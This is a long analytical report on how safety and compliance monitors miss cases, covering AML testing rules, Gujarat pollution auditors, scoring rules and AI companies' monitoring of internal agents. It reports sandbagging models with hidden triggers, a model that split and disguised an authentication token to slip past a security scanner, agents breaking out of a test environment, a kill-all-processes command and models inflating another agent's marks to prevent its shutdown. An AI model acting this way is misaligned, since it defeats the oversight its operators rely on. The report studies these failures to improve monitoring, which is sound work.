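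The added sentence also must not change the reporting standard. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32–71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", but those judges were following instructions. An operator who tells a monitor to report only clear and significant violations is likewise asking for fewer alerts. Both versions of the test should state the same standard, and one should add only that alerts are unwelcome.

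Customer details need similar care. A million-dollar transfer is less surprising from a rich customer than from a student, so changing a customer's wealth also changes the evidence of wrongdoing. Changing a label such as "priority client" is safer. To test whether a monitor is lenient towards its own actions, an operator has to change where the action appears in the conversation, because labelling an action as the monitor's own had little effect in the self-attribution experiments.

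### A stricter criterion or weaker discrimination?

Bad cases alone can't show whether pressure made the monitor stricter about what it flags or worse at telling bad cases from harmless ones. The operator therefore also needs harmless cases in both versions. Suppose the monitor flags 50 of 500 harmless cases under neutral instructions. The table shows three possible results under pressure, each with a hit rate of 70%.

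| Instructions | Hit rate | Harmless cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 86% | 50 (10%) | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Pressure, possible result A | 70% | 17 (3%) | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Pressure, possible result B | 70% | 50 (10%) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Pressure, possible result C | 70% | 117 (23%) | 1.3 | 0.1 |

In result A, only the criterion has changed, so lowering the threshold would restore most of the lost alerts. In result C, only discrimination has changed, so a lower threshold would bring many more false alarms. In result B, both have changed.

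Gupta and colleagues report enough detail for this comparison in their experiment on stated consequences. The table shows how the judges treated 150 subtly harmful answers and 150 acceptable ones from one benchmark, without and with the warning about retraining.

| Judge | Subtly harmful answers flagged | Acceptable answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% → 32.7% | 10.0% → 7.3% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 1.0 |
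| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% → 26.0% | 9.4% → 6.0% | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% → 32.7% | 14.0% → 12.0% | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.7 → 0.8 |

All three judges became slightly less willing to call an answer unsafe, while their ability to tell safe answers from unsafe ones barely changed. The shifts are small, but they fit a monitor that is holding back rather than one that has lost ability. All three were also poor at telling the answers apart to begin with, so the warning did not cause most of their misses.

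### Unable or unwilling?

In the 500-case example, the monitor flagged 90 cases under neutral instructions that it left unflagged under pressure. A few of those differences are random, but the monitor must have been able to recognise most of the 90 cases. The 60 cases it missed both times are harder to explain, because it may not understand them or it may be holding back even under neutral instructions.

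To find out, the operator can change the incentives further by telling the monitor that misses have serious consequences, or that a report will have none for the actor. If the monitor then catches many of the 60 cases without raising more false alarms, it already had the ability to catch them. If false alarms also rise, it may just be flagging everything more readily.

The operator can also ask the monitor how likely a case is to be bad, along with its decision. If the standard calls for an alert above 30% and the monitor doesn't flag a case it rates at 70%, lack of understanding can't be the reason. A low probability is less informative because pressure can distort the estimate, as the severity of errors did for Kudum and colleagues' code reviewers. Asking for the probability in a separate conversation, without the pressure, reduces this problem.

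A monitor's internal activity can provide evidence that doesn't depend on its answers. Researchers can train a probe on this activity, using cases already known to be bad or harmless. If the probe separates the bad cases the monitor missed from harmless ones, the monitor's activity contains information about a relevant difference. That doesn't prove that the monitor understood the difference or chose to ignore it, since models may contain information that they never use in their decisions.

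Further training can also help show that a monitor is holding back. If a few examples greatly improve the monitor's discrimination, it probably had most of the ability already, because a few examples can't teach much. AISI researchers tried this method and several others on models that other researchers had built to deceive them.

### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The blue team had to identify which models had been trained this way. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' internal activity, then 80 more in which it could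 also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but switched languages at times | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | A harmless weak model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

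The blue team was right about one model of five in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Its suspicion percentages may be exaggerated, because to win it had to give each sandbagging model at least 90% and each harmless one no more than 50%.

Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Yew made similar mistakes because it was weak, but the blue team expected more from a model of that size and took the mistakes as a sign of deception. Prompting worked no better, because irrelevant prompts, including Bible verses, sometimes improved harmless models as much as sandbagging ones.

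Deception probes gave clearly raised readings on Cedar, but the team did not trust them enough to act on them. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed to detect Oak's underperformance.

Training worked best. After training on a single correct answer, Cedar performed at least as well as it did with its trigger. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but in a later test it raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. However, Baobab, a harmless model, also gained 10 points on science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers use such training as a precaution.

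The exercise involved only one blue team, and the models were older open models that took ordinary tests rather than acting as monitors. The red team had also trained the models directly to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms to pursue its own goal.

The method needs extra care with a monitor, because training on one correctly flagged case may teach it to flag everything more often. Suppose the hit rate on planted cases rises from 50% to 90% after this training. If false alarms rise from 5% to 40%, d′ stays at about 1.6 or falls slightly, and the training has only loosened the criterion. If false alarms stay at 5%, d′ rises from 1.6 to 2.9. A single example is unlikely to teach a monitor that much, so it was probably performing below its ability before the training.

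## What must operators test or publish about missed cases?

US rules require banks to test their monitoring systems but do not specify what the tests should measure. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank's anti-money-laundering programme must include independent testing. The bank's own staff may do this if they are independent of the work they test.

### New York's Part 504

New York's Department of Financial Services adopted a more detailed rule, Part 504, in 2016 for the institutions it regulates. According to ACAMS Today's *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (2021), an institution must use detection scenarios with thresholds designed to detect potential money laundering, and must document those thresholds and the assumptions behind them. It must also test the whole system before and after deploying it. Where relevant, the tests cover the input data, the logic of the scenarios,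 the validation of any models and the system's output.

The board or senior officers must also certify each year that they have taken all necessary steps to confirm compliance, according to Standard Chartered's *New York State DFS Rule 504* (2017).

This kind of testing would catch some causes of missed cases. For example, a test that followed the data from branch to alert should have revealed the gap in U.S. Bank's coverage of Western Union transfers. A strict threshold is harder to catch, because the software may be applying it exactly as documented. Part 504 doesn't require a miss rate, so two banks could document their systems equally well while one misses 5% of reportable cases and the other 45%.

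Regulators could reasonably decide not to require a miss rate. Misses are rare among unflagged cases, so a precise estimate can take tens of thousands of reviews, and the result depends on what reviewers consider suspicious. Regulators could instead require banks to test cases below the alert threshold and ask them to report the results. U.S. Bank and Merrill Lynch both did such testing, so it is practical.

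### Model validation and the British rules

Alvarez & Marsal (2017) traces Part 504 to the federal examination manual, earlier enforcement orders and the model-risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. That guidance asked banks to validate their models, partly by comparing the models' outputs with what happened. This comparison is easy for a monitor's alerts, because someone has investigated them, and hard for activity it didn't flag. A bank that validates its monitor only on investigated alerts can estimate the monitor's precision but not how many cases it missed.

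Britain's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 similarly require a firm to have an independent audit function, where its size and the nature of its business warrant one, to examine whether its controls are adequate and effective. Testing effectiveness is more relevant to missed cases than checking documentation, but the regulations set no method for measuring it and no maximum miss rate.

US regulators sometimes require a bank to look for cases it missed, but usually after they have found a problem, as the OCC did at Community Federal. Such a review can produce a good count of missed cases, but only long after the money has moved.

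### FinCEN's proposed rule

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes. The public comment period closed on 9 June, according to the accounting firm BDO, and the rules were still a proposal in July.

Under the proposal, if a bank has established a proper programme but runs it badly, regulators could take enforcement action only over "significant or systemic" failures. Banking regulators would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before any significant supervisory action. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) quotes a further assurance that regulators would not second-guess a bank's "reasonable determinations regarding appropriate resource allocation".

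This could help a bank that stops reviewing low-value alerts and moves its investigators to more serious cases, which is often sensible. It could also help a bank that sets its thresholds to suit a small staff, depending on what regulators consider reasonable. Regulators seem to consider some staffing levels too low. In March 2026, a month before the proposal, FinCEN fined the brokerage Canaccord Genuity $80 million after finding that its programme had too few resources for the risks of its business.

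U.S. Bank's caps would probably count as systemic, since they limited its six busiest queries for years. In less obvious cases, someone would have to estimate how much the bank had missed before calling the failure significant. The proposal would therefore make such estimates more valuable to regulators. A bank that had none could more easily describe each miss as an isolated error. BDO expects the higher bar for enforcement to come with more pressure to show that programmes work in practice. If so, regulators will need some evidence about unflagged cases.

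### What AI companies publish about their monitors

AI companies face a newer version of the same problem when they use AI agents for their own research and engineering. An agent with the wrong goals could, for example, sabotage research into its own risks. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines the systems companies use to catch such behaviour. In offline monitoring, an AI monitor reads transcripts of agents' work after the fact and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers.

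Anthropic and OpenAI test these monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. The two companies were the only ones GovAI knew of that had published anything about their offline monitoring. GovAI concludes that the published information isn't enough for outsiders to judge how well either company's system works overall.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. Suppose monitors cover 80% of agents' work and flag 95% of the synthetic attacks there. The filters then send 70% of the flagged transcripts to reviewers, who escalate 80% of those they read. The company could truthfully publish a figure of 95%, but reviewers would escalate only about 43% of all attacks. That figure assumes attacks are spread evenly across monitored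 and unmonitored work. An agent that knew where the monitors weren't running could avoid detection much more often.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times, and 100 of these cases are obvious. The monitor catches all the obvious cases and 90 of the other 900, while employees notice 20 of the obvious ones. The monitor then catches everything the employees notice, but only 19% of the misbehaviour. Capture–recapture, which estimates the total number of cases from the overlap between two searches, would wrongly imply that the monitor missed nothing, because it caught every case the employees found.

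Agreement with employees is still worth checking, because missing something an employee spotted in passing would show that a monitor is seriously flawed. But agreement alone can't establish that a monitor is good.

### GovAI's five recommendations

GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the whole system sends to human review;
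3. report the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long detection takes after an attack;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they are meant to represent.

The first three figures would let an outsider do the calculation above. In that example, they would be 80%, 66.5% and 80%. The fourth matters because offline monitoring can't stop an action that has already happened. Two systems with the same hit rate offer very different protection if one raises the alarm in ten minutes and the other in ten days.

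The fifth is the hardest to verify from outside. A company can improve its published figures by testing its monitor on more obvious attacks, perhaps without meaning to, and AI models are already fairly good at telling test transcripts from real ones. Companies could publish some of the attacks, but they might then end up in the training data of later monitors. Companies could avoid this by letting an outside evaluator read the attacks in private.

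The list omits two useful figures. One is the false-alarm rate. It matters because a system could score 100% on the second measure by sending every transcript to human review, which would soon overwhelm the reviewers. The other is how often misbehaviour appears in a random sample of real transcripts that no monitor flagged. This is needed because synthetic attacks cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought of, and agents sometimes find others.

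### OpenAI's accounts since July 2026

OpenAI ran into this problem with a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that the company's existing tests had missed. In one, a security scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled it while its program was running, so the complete token was never exposed to the scanner. A monitor that checks each action separately could easily pass every step.

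OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can stop it while it runs. To test the monitor, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before. OpenAI considered everything they missed to be low-severity, but it gives no miss rate.

That is encouraging but hard to interpret. The situations came from incidents that OpenAI already knew about, so they are weak evidence about misbehaviour that nobody had noticed. The model also didn't always misbehave again in the replay, so a session without an alert isn't necessarily a miss. Some of the "low-severity" cases are debatable. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using, and the command did no harm because it timed out. OpenAI deserves credit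 for describing these cases, because readers couldn't otherwise disagree with its judgement.

OpenAI also says it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access to the model. That claim depends partly on how well the monitor works, because a serious circumvention that the monitor missed might have gone unnoticed.

Around the same time, other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A test that measured only whether the monitor flagged a signal would count it as a success even if nobody acted on it. GovAI's third recommendation is meant to expose such failures.

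OpenAI's October 2026 account of how it detects misalignment lists three ways of checking its monitors: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. OpenAI also says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This addresses part of GovAI's first recommendation. The traffic audits could supply the missing figure on unflagged transcripts if they include a random sample of those transcripts. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test by one employee each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Both had deep access to OpenAI's code, monitor settings and staff.

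Missed cases can also distort other safety claims. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists internal monitoring as one way the company measures whether its models behave as intended. If a monitor starts to under-report, the agents it watches will appear better behaved. A company that reports a fall in detected misbehaviour should therefore also show that its monitor still catches as large a share of it as before.

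### What the law requires of AI companies

The laws that come closest to covering this monitoring mostly concern evaluations, audits and risk reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, commits its signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Such a test may show that a model can evade oversight, but it does not by itself show how often the company's own monitor would catch the model doing so.

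Illinois's SB 315 comes closer, because it requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess how well their measures against catastrophic risks work. Monitoring of internal agents could be one of those measures. The bill also requires a yearly independent audit, but the audit covers compliance with the bill's requirements. A company could pass by carrying out the tests it had promised, even if they were easy, much as a bank can satisfy Part 504 with a well-documented threshold that flags too few transactions.

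California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A careful assessment would have to consider how much the company's monitors miss. But as Charnock and colleagues describe them, none of these three measures sets a minimum hit rate or requires a company to publish its miss rate.

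### How banks and AI companies compare

Bank supervisors have much stronger rights of access than outside evaluators of AI companies. US law provides for on-site examinations, and banks must give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. Evaluators of AI companies mostly depend on an invitation. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

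The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. If they keep that promise, counting missed cases could be easier at an AI company than at a bank. An AI company can keep a full transcript of what an agent did and replay the situation, while a bank often sees only its own side of a transaction and may never learn what the money was for.

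The two fields also differ in who does the testing. A bank can use its own staff for the legally required independent testing, but government examiners can check the results, and certain senior US examiners can't accept paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. AI evaluators have no government role, and a company that dislikes their findings may be able to choose someone else next time. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments in which the evaluator controls the wording of the report and the company can remove only sensitive information. They also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company withhold a high miss rate, so readers would have to assume that the published results were skewed towards favourable ones.

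AI companies publish incomplete figures about their monitors, but they still publish more than banks do. Banks have some good reasons to be discreet, because criminals could use a miss rate for each type of crime to choose which ones to commit. An overall rate would be much less useful to them. The public usually learns about a bank's misses from an enforcement case. The results of U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests from 2011, for instance, became public only in 2018. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators of AI companies to publish detailed reports at least every three months.

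## Which rewards and checks make accurate reporting the better choice?

A duty to test a monitor achieves little if the company under test also chooses and pays the tester. From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily, and each factory hired its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose about half of 473 factories, changed their auditors' incentives, and compared them with the rest.

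### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors visited a factory three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running. But factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors probably invented many of their readings.

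The researchers had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit 73% of the time, compared with 19% for the repeats. If factories had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, the repeat readings would have clustered there too. Some factories were also much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Writing down a number just under the limit was probably less work than measuring, so some auditors may have filed false reports to save effort as well as to please the client.

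In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that could not audit these factories made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The accuracy measure averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so chance errors in opposite directions cancelled out and consistent bias remained.

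Under the old system, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher for auditors' readings than for repeat readings. Under the new system, it was about 5 points higher. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' smoke readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

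Pollution at the reformed factories fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated fall. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, probably because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold.

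### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every reformed factory got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory, but the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher than the old price. Without back-checks, an auditor could have earned more by taking the higher fee and still inventing the readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, factories would still have chosen their auditors, so auditors would still have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

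The evidence on two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed factories fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have caused the rise, but the other factories showed no such rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors working under the old system became more accurate after an unexpected back-check.

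### When the watcher and the watched can make a deal

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) explains why such arrangements fail. In its main example, a worker makes parts for an owner who cannot judge their quality directly, so an engineer samples them and tells the owner how many are faulty. Tirole assumes that the engineer learns about the faults without extra effort and can always understate them.

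If the owner can see every payment, a fixed salary is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two can agree on whichever report brings them the most money and share the gain. The owner then learns nothing from the report and would do better not to hire an engineer.

This result is extreme because the owner never learns anything else about quality. If customers later returned faulty parts, the owner could tie the engineer's pay to the returns. Tirole expects most hidden rewards to be favours rather than money. He also argues that long relationships make such deals easier to sustain, which is a reason to rotate supervisors.

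The owner can also pay the supervisor for reporting bad news. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) sets the necessary reward at the amount an honest report would cost the supervised person, multiplied by the share of a bribe that reaches the supervisor. For example, if an honest report would cost a manager $1,000 and 40% of any bribe is lost in keeping it secret, the supervisor could receive at most $600 from the manager, so a $600 reward is enough. The model assumes that supervisors cannot fabricate evidence. If they could, the reward would encourage false accusations.

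*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) supplements internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may send in external auditors at random to save money. Punishing the manager more harshly has a drawback, because it raises the bribe the manager is willing to pay.

Real external auditors can collude too. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) therefore considers two supervisors who are both willing to take bribes. Suppose the truth would cost a manager $1,000. The manager can't profitably pay more than that in total bribes, so at least one supervisor gets $500 or less. If the owner pays $600 to a supervisor who exposes the other's lie, and the liar's punishment is worse than losing a $600 bribe, both do best to tell the truth.

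Two supervisors are expensive, so the owner may send the second only some of the time. Under the paper's limits on rewards and punishments, this deters collusion only if the owner sometimes tells the second supervisor that another has already reported. A supervisor who knows they are second can earn the reward by exposing a lie, and so demands a larger bribe than the manager can afford. Where bribery is not a concern, it is usually better to hide the first decision so that it doesn't influence the second.

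Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a supervisor who misreports a finding from one who accepts payment to stop looking. U.S. Bank's decision to end below-threshold testing resembled the second type, although no outsider paid for it. Preventing all collusion may cost too much. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that an owner who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes.

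Some operators take money from the people they police, as Meta does from its advertisers. The theory fits AI models less well. The models that inflated another agent's marks to prevent its shutdown received no bribe for a reward to outbid. Lowering the stakes may work better in such cases. If an alert leads to a careful review instead of an automatic shutdown, a monitor has less reason to withhold it.

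### Rewarding a model for its probabilities

A developer can reward a monitor for accuracy during training, but the form of the reward matters. If only correct verdicts are rewarded, the monitor is encouraged to stay silent about any case that is probably harmless. *SanSi* (2026) explains that such a reward trains the monitor's answer rather than the probability it assigns to that answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) adds that the resulting model is likely to be overconfident.

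The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared error of a stated probability. If the monitor reports a probability r that a case is bad, the penalty is (1 − r)² when the case turns out to be bad and r² when it turns out to be harmless. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The monitor's report does not affect the last term. The term before it is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the best report is the true probability. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, gives the same result for any number of outcomes.

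If the developer wants fewer alerts and adds a penalty of k times the stated probability r, the monitor has to minimise (r − p)² + kr, and its best report falls from p to p − k/2. With k = 0.2, every report falls by 0.1, but not below zero. The table shows this for a case with a 30% chance of being bad.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | With the added charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
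| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | **0.26** |
| 0.3 | **0.21** | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

An operator that knew about the charge could add 0.1 back to most reports. But every case with a true probability below 10% is reported as zero, so no adjustment can distinguish a 9% case from a harmless one. In the earlier example, where society's threshold was about 1%, this charge would hide every case between 1% and 10%.

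Even a technical safeguard can distort reports. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, rewards a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A stated probability of zero would bring an infinite penalty if the event occurred, so developers may treat anything below 0.001 as 0.001. *AlphaBet* shows that this floor makes the score improper. Reporting zero now brings no larger penalty than reporting 0.001 if the case is bad, and scores slightly higher if it is harmless. A monitor therefore gets its best expected score by reporting zero for any case with less than about a 0.27% chance of being bad. In the million-case example, where one case in 1,000 is bad, this would include cases with twice the average risk.

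Developers can also use the Brier score in reinforcement learning. In *SanSi*, the model picks an answer, gets 1 point if it is right, and loses points equal to the probability it gave that answer. Unlike the penalty in the table, this deduction applies to "harmless" as well as "bad", so it does not favour silence. On average, this reward pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score. In three runs, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.076, compared with 0.093 for ordinary supervised training, and accuracy was almost the same. The improvement is small, and supervised training is simpler when the right answers are known.

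A monitor may also have to name the suspected offence and say how confident it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) examines rewards that combine a point for a correct answer with a score for stated confidence. If that score is a Brier score, an honest model's expected reward always rises with its chance of being right. This isn't true of a logarithmic score, so a model unsure which offence it is seeing could earn more by naming one it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence.

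The developer can apply all these rules only to cases whose outcome is known. If the developer scores only the cases that reviewers open, even the Brier score can reward under-reporting. On a case with a 30% chance of being bad, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21 if someone reviews the case, while a report low enough to avoid review has no penalty. The developer therefore has to score a random sample that includes unflagged cases.

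### Who should set the threshold

If a monitor is trained to state probabilities, someone else should decide what to flag. The right threshold for flagging depends on the consequences of missed problems and false alarms, which can change over time. An operator can change a threshold without retraining the model, and an auditor can see it in the settings. A preference for fewer alerts is much harder to find once it is part of the model's scores.

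Keeping the consequences of errors and the alert threshold out of the monitor's prompt also helps. Kudum and colleagues' code reviewers changed their probability estimates when the prompt described those consequences. Gujarat's auditors knew the legal limit, and many of their readings fell just below it. A model that knew the threshold might learn to produce scores just below it if its training rewarded fewer alerts.

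Stated probabilities also leave a record of what the operator chose not to review. If a monitor's probabilities are accurate and the operator ignores 10,000 cases rated at 10%, the operator should expect about 1,000 of them to be bad. It may still have a good reason for ignoring them, but it can't reasonably say it didn't know that some were likely to be bad. Random checks have to confirm the probabilities, because a monitor that rates every case at 1% would make any review threshold look safe.

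Separating the two jobs doesn't help much if the person who sets the threshold also pays the reviewers and bears only part of the harm from misses. A risk committee with its own budget could set the threshold, or a regulator could require the operator to justify it. The monitor's probabilities would be equally useful under either arrangement.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an operator saves $50 by leaving a bad case unflagged. An independent checker re-examines 2% of unflagged cases and recognises 80% of the misses among them, so it finds 1.6% of all misses. Silence costs the operator more than it saves only if:

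0.02 × 0.8 × penalty > $50

The penalty for each discovered miss therefore has to exceed $3,125. The table shows how this threshold changes with the quality and frequency of the checks.

| Unflagged cases rechecked | Misses recognised on recheck | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | $312.50 |
| 2% | 80% | $3,125 |
| 2% | 25% | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 80% | $62,500 |

These figures apply to a case that the operator knows is bad. If the case has only a 10% chance of being bad, failing to flag it is a miss only one time in ten, so the penalty has to exceed $31,250. To make flagging worthwhile for every case with more than a 1% chance of being bad, the penalty has to reach $312,500.

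Rechecks can cost more than the reviews the operator avoided. In the million-case example, rechecking 2% of unflagged cases would take about 20,000 reviews and cost $1 million at $50 each. That is twice what the operator saved on false alarms by adopting the stricter criterion. The checker can reduce this cost by sampling cases with higher stated probabilities more often. The penalty can then be lower in the heavily sampled groups and higher in the others, so that the monitor never gains by withholding a flag.

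### What a penalty means for a model

A fine leaves a bank with less money, and its managers can change the threshold to avoid another one. A penalty for a model is a number that a training procedure uses to adjust the model's parameters, so if the operator runs a fixed version, a penalty for yesterday's miss has no effect until someone retrains it. Liu and colleagues' experiment showed that describing penalties in the prompt is a poor substitute for applying them in training.

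Rare, heavy penalties may deter a company, which can anticipate them, but they make poor training signals. Suppose a monitor misses 1,000 bad cases under the 2% recheck scheme. Training would record a $50 saving for each miss and a $3,125 penalty for only about 16 of them. The totals balance, but the model can learn what it should have flagged from only those 16 or so examples, which may omit some kinds of crime. Some training methods also rescale rewards, which is one reason raising the penalty had so little effect in Canale's experiment. A developer should therefore recheck many cases during training and use moderate penalties.

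Whoever gains from under-reporting should pay the $3,125 penalty. This is usually the operator, which saves on reviewers. If an outside developer supplies the monitor, the operator can tie part of the fee to back-checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But the developer should not pay for misses caused by a threshold the operator chose. A log of the monitor's stated probabilities helps to divide the blame. If the monitor gave a missed case a 60% probability and nobody read it, the operator's settings are at fault. If it gave many such cases 1%, the problem is more likely to be in the model or its training.

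### Over-reporting and training to the test

A penalty for misses alone can push an operator towards reporting everything, as in Takáts's model of banks. The Brier score avoids this in training because it penalises exaggeration as much as understatement. If the true probability is 30%, reporting 90% raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.57. Operators need a similar counterweight, such as a charge for each false alarm they pass to investigators. This charge should apply to the decision to flag, not to the stated probability. Operators and investigators can both see that decision, and charging for it doesn't distort the monitor's estimates.

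Planted cases are a risky source of rewards because a monitor may learn to recognise them. Gujarat's back-checks avoided this problem by repeating measurements at real factories, and auditors could not tell in advance which readings the engineers would check. A developer can do the same by basing rewards on random rechecks of real cases. Planted cases can then serve as a separate test, and a widening gap between the results on planted cases and on rechecked ones would be a warning.

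### Checkers with the same blind spots

The condition for back-checks assumes that the checker recognises 80% of the monitor's misses. A checker that catches 80% of all bad cases may do much worse on the ones the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor and a checker each miss 200 of 1,000 bad cases. If their errors are independent, the checker catches about 160 of the monitor's 200 misses. If they miss 150 of the same cases, it catches only 50, or 25%. The necessary penalty then rises from $3,125 to $10,000, although testing each system separately would give the same results in both scenarios.

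AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between people.

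Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. If n checkers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study in which nine leading AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. By this formula, their average correlation was about 0.44, and a hundred such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 votes. The paper also explains that disagreements within a panel can reveal individual errors but not errors that every member shares.

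A second checker may repeat the first one's errors even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with a model designed to make decisions, and found that the ordinary judges repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors. A second checker is more likely to help if it has different information, such as complaints from victims or records of what an agent's commands did. Human reviewers can add some of the independence that models lack, although they can also miss rare cases. Planted cases also help, because their correct answers do not depend on another model's judgement.

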